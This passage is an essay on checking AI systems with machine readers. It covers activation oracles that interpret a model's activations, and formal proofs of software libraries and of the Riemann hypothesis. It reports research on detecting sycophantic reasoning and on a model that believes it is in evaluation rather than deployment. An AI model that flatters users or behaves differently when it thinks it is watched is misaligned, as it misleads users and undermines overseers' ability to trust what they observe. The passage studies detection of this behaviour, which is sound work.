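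To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second half using activations from the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half alone. They also supplied activations from five layers instead of one. With these and some smaller changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Its answers still often contained invented details. Extra training on particular tasks did not make it better than linear probes, simple detectors that add up activations with fixed weights.

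Oracles seem most useful for open-ended questions about what a model is about to do. When a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle explained the reason better from the last 50 tokens' activations than the model itself did from the full text. The oracle did much worse when it received only the last token's activations. Bauer and colleagues note that in many other cases, people can reach the same insight by reading the model's reasoning.

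The oracle can also detect more than its worded answers show. Asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured whatever would please the user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "no". But when one sycophantic case was paired with one non-sycophantic case, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case about 83 per cent of the time.

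Asking the same question repeatedly gives a partial check. On a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. For every 1,000 questions, this would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them correct. The oracle would give no usable answer to the other 806 questions.

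Checking whether repeated answers agree won't catch an error that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training. The activations may contain a concept that such an oracle fails to report, even if it gives the same answer ten times.

The reader can be smaller than the model it reads. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights learned to reconstruct text from the activations of a model 40 times its size. It scored 0.520 on a question-answering test, slightly above the 0.496 of an activation oracle built from the larger model. A smaller reader needs less compute, but reconstructing text is what Bauer and colleagues try to rule out, so the result is weak evidence that a small model can report on reasoning that never appears in the text.

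Researchers would most like to use oracles when they can't rely on what the model itself says. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It presents the two options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. A one-word reply contains nothing a person can check, so researchers would have to look for other evidence, for instance by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the answer implies.

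### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is 83 × 97, even if the two factors came from an unreliable source. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build a service for checking software, in which untrusted parties do the difficult work and only the programs that validate their results have to be trustworthy.

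Formal proofs extend the principle to claims about an unlimited number of cases. A proof checker, like the one that verified the four-colour proof, tests each step against fixed rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model generates another.

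For example, suppose a program reads a file of n bytes, numbered from 0 to n − 1. A counter i holds the position of the next byte and starts at 0. The program reads a byte only if i is less than n, and then adds 1 to i. Since i is never negative, every byte it reads lies inside the file. This short argument covers files of every length, which no amount of testing could do.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger application in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude wrote proofs about 123 widely used software libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had test programs that fed these libraries huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crashed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these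 test programs. They establish that each program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 10 to the power 150 million such inputs.

The work took a few weeks, and Claude corrected bugs it found along the way. The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test program. Reading all 180 million lines at two seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 34 years. Nobody has to read them, because the core of a proof checker called Rocq has checked every step.

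### What a person still has to read

A person still has to check that the proof establishes the right statement. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 machine-checked files along with mathematical papers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the files did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A checker can't detect this kind of mistake, because it only tests whether the proof is valid for the theorem stated in the file.

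Even a short statement needs careful reading. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes discusses a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, another proof-checking system. One of its main theorems, which takes four lines, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't guarantee that files get any smaller, since it would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged.

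Over a weekend, an AI agent ran the program about 105 million times with inputs meant to break it. It found no memory errors in the code the proofs covered, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in a module that opens archives, which could run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about that module. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume works correctly.

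The Anthropic proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. If the real system differs from this description in a way that matters, the program could still crash. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language, but that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux still need checking. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proven properties instead.

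The amount a person has to read can grow much more slowly than the amount of proof. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that people can define once how to generate the statements for a whole class of tasks, however many proofs machines then write. The existing tests played a similar role in the October project, because they already determined what a successful run was. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications and models.

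That bottleneck is much worse for neural networks. Nobody has defined "never deceives the user" as exactly as "never reads outside the file". Some properties of networks are exact, such as the accuracy of small networks that pick the largest of four numbers, but short proofs of that accuracy have given only weak guarantees. The software around a network is a better candidate for proof, for example a program that discards any output except ten permitted labels.

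### A proof that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude as 17.4 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was in Lean's standard mathematical library before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

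Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran many of the checks, told NPR, "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but he was more confident in it than in any other proof. The four-colour proof raised similar doubts, but people at least understood its plan. There is an outline of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can explain why the decisive steps work.

A machine's proof can be much longer than the one people need. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would fill about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary. Fermat's Last Theorem is an encouraging comparison. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages, though it relied on a large body of earlier work. Claude wrote 13 million lines when it formalized the proof in Lean, according to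 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Some proofs of many millions of lines have a version that specialists can follow, though someone has to find it.

A readable version might also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the successful check was no evidence that the written argument was right. An explanation of a neural network can likewise predict the network's outputs correctly but misdescribe the steps that produce them.

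### Does delegation only move the problem?

One could object that machine readers only replace one system we don't understand with another. An activation oracle is as large as the network it describes, and nobody knows how it arrives at its answers. If we ask a third model to explain the oracle, we have to trust the third model. Karvonen and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their method gives up insight into mechanisms in exchange for simplicity, and that researchers can't use it to build a cumulative understanding of how a model works.

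People already rely on experts and instruments they can't fully inspect. Linux developers depend on modules that others wrote, and a doctor can use a scanner without knowing how its software constructs the image. We trust a thermometer because it reads correctly in melting ice and boiling water and agrees with other thermometers. Durán and Formanek's account of justified trust allows the same kind of evidence for trusting a computer program.

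How far this supports an oracle depends on how well researchers can calibrate it. They can plant a secret in each test model and count how often the oracle finds it, but these models may differ greatly from one that acquired its aims in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test models are much simpler than realistic ones. An oracle that starts as a copy of the model under study might also share some of its faults, whereas a second doctor's mistakes are at least partly independent of the first's.

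The objection is weaker for proof checking because trust in the result ultimately depends on a small program. People can read this checker or write another in a different language, as several did before the Riemann proof appeared. This makes the result trustworthy but no easier to understand.

Whether a person gains understanding depends on what the machine returns. Suppose a bank employee asks why a model refused a loan, and the machine returns 100 words about five features and how they affected one another. She can follow the account, change the applicant's income, and see whether the decision changes as the account predicts. She then understands something about the decision, even though a machine wrote the catalogue and found the relevant entries. If the machine replies only that the decision was fair, she has to trust that claim without an explanation.

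Checks of this kind work much less well for claims that something is absent. If a machine labels all ten million features harmless and an inspector finds no mistakes in a random sample of 3,000, nearly 10,000 of the labels could still be wrong.
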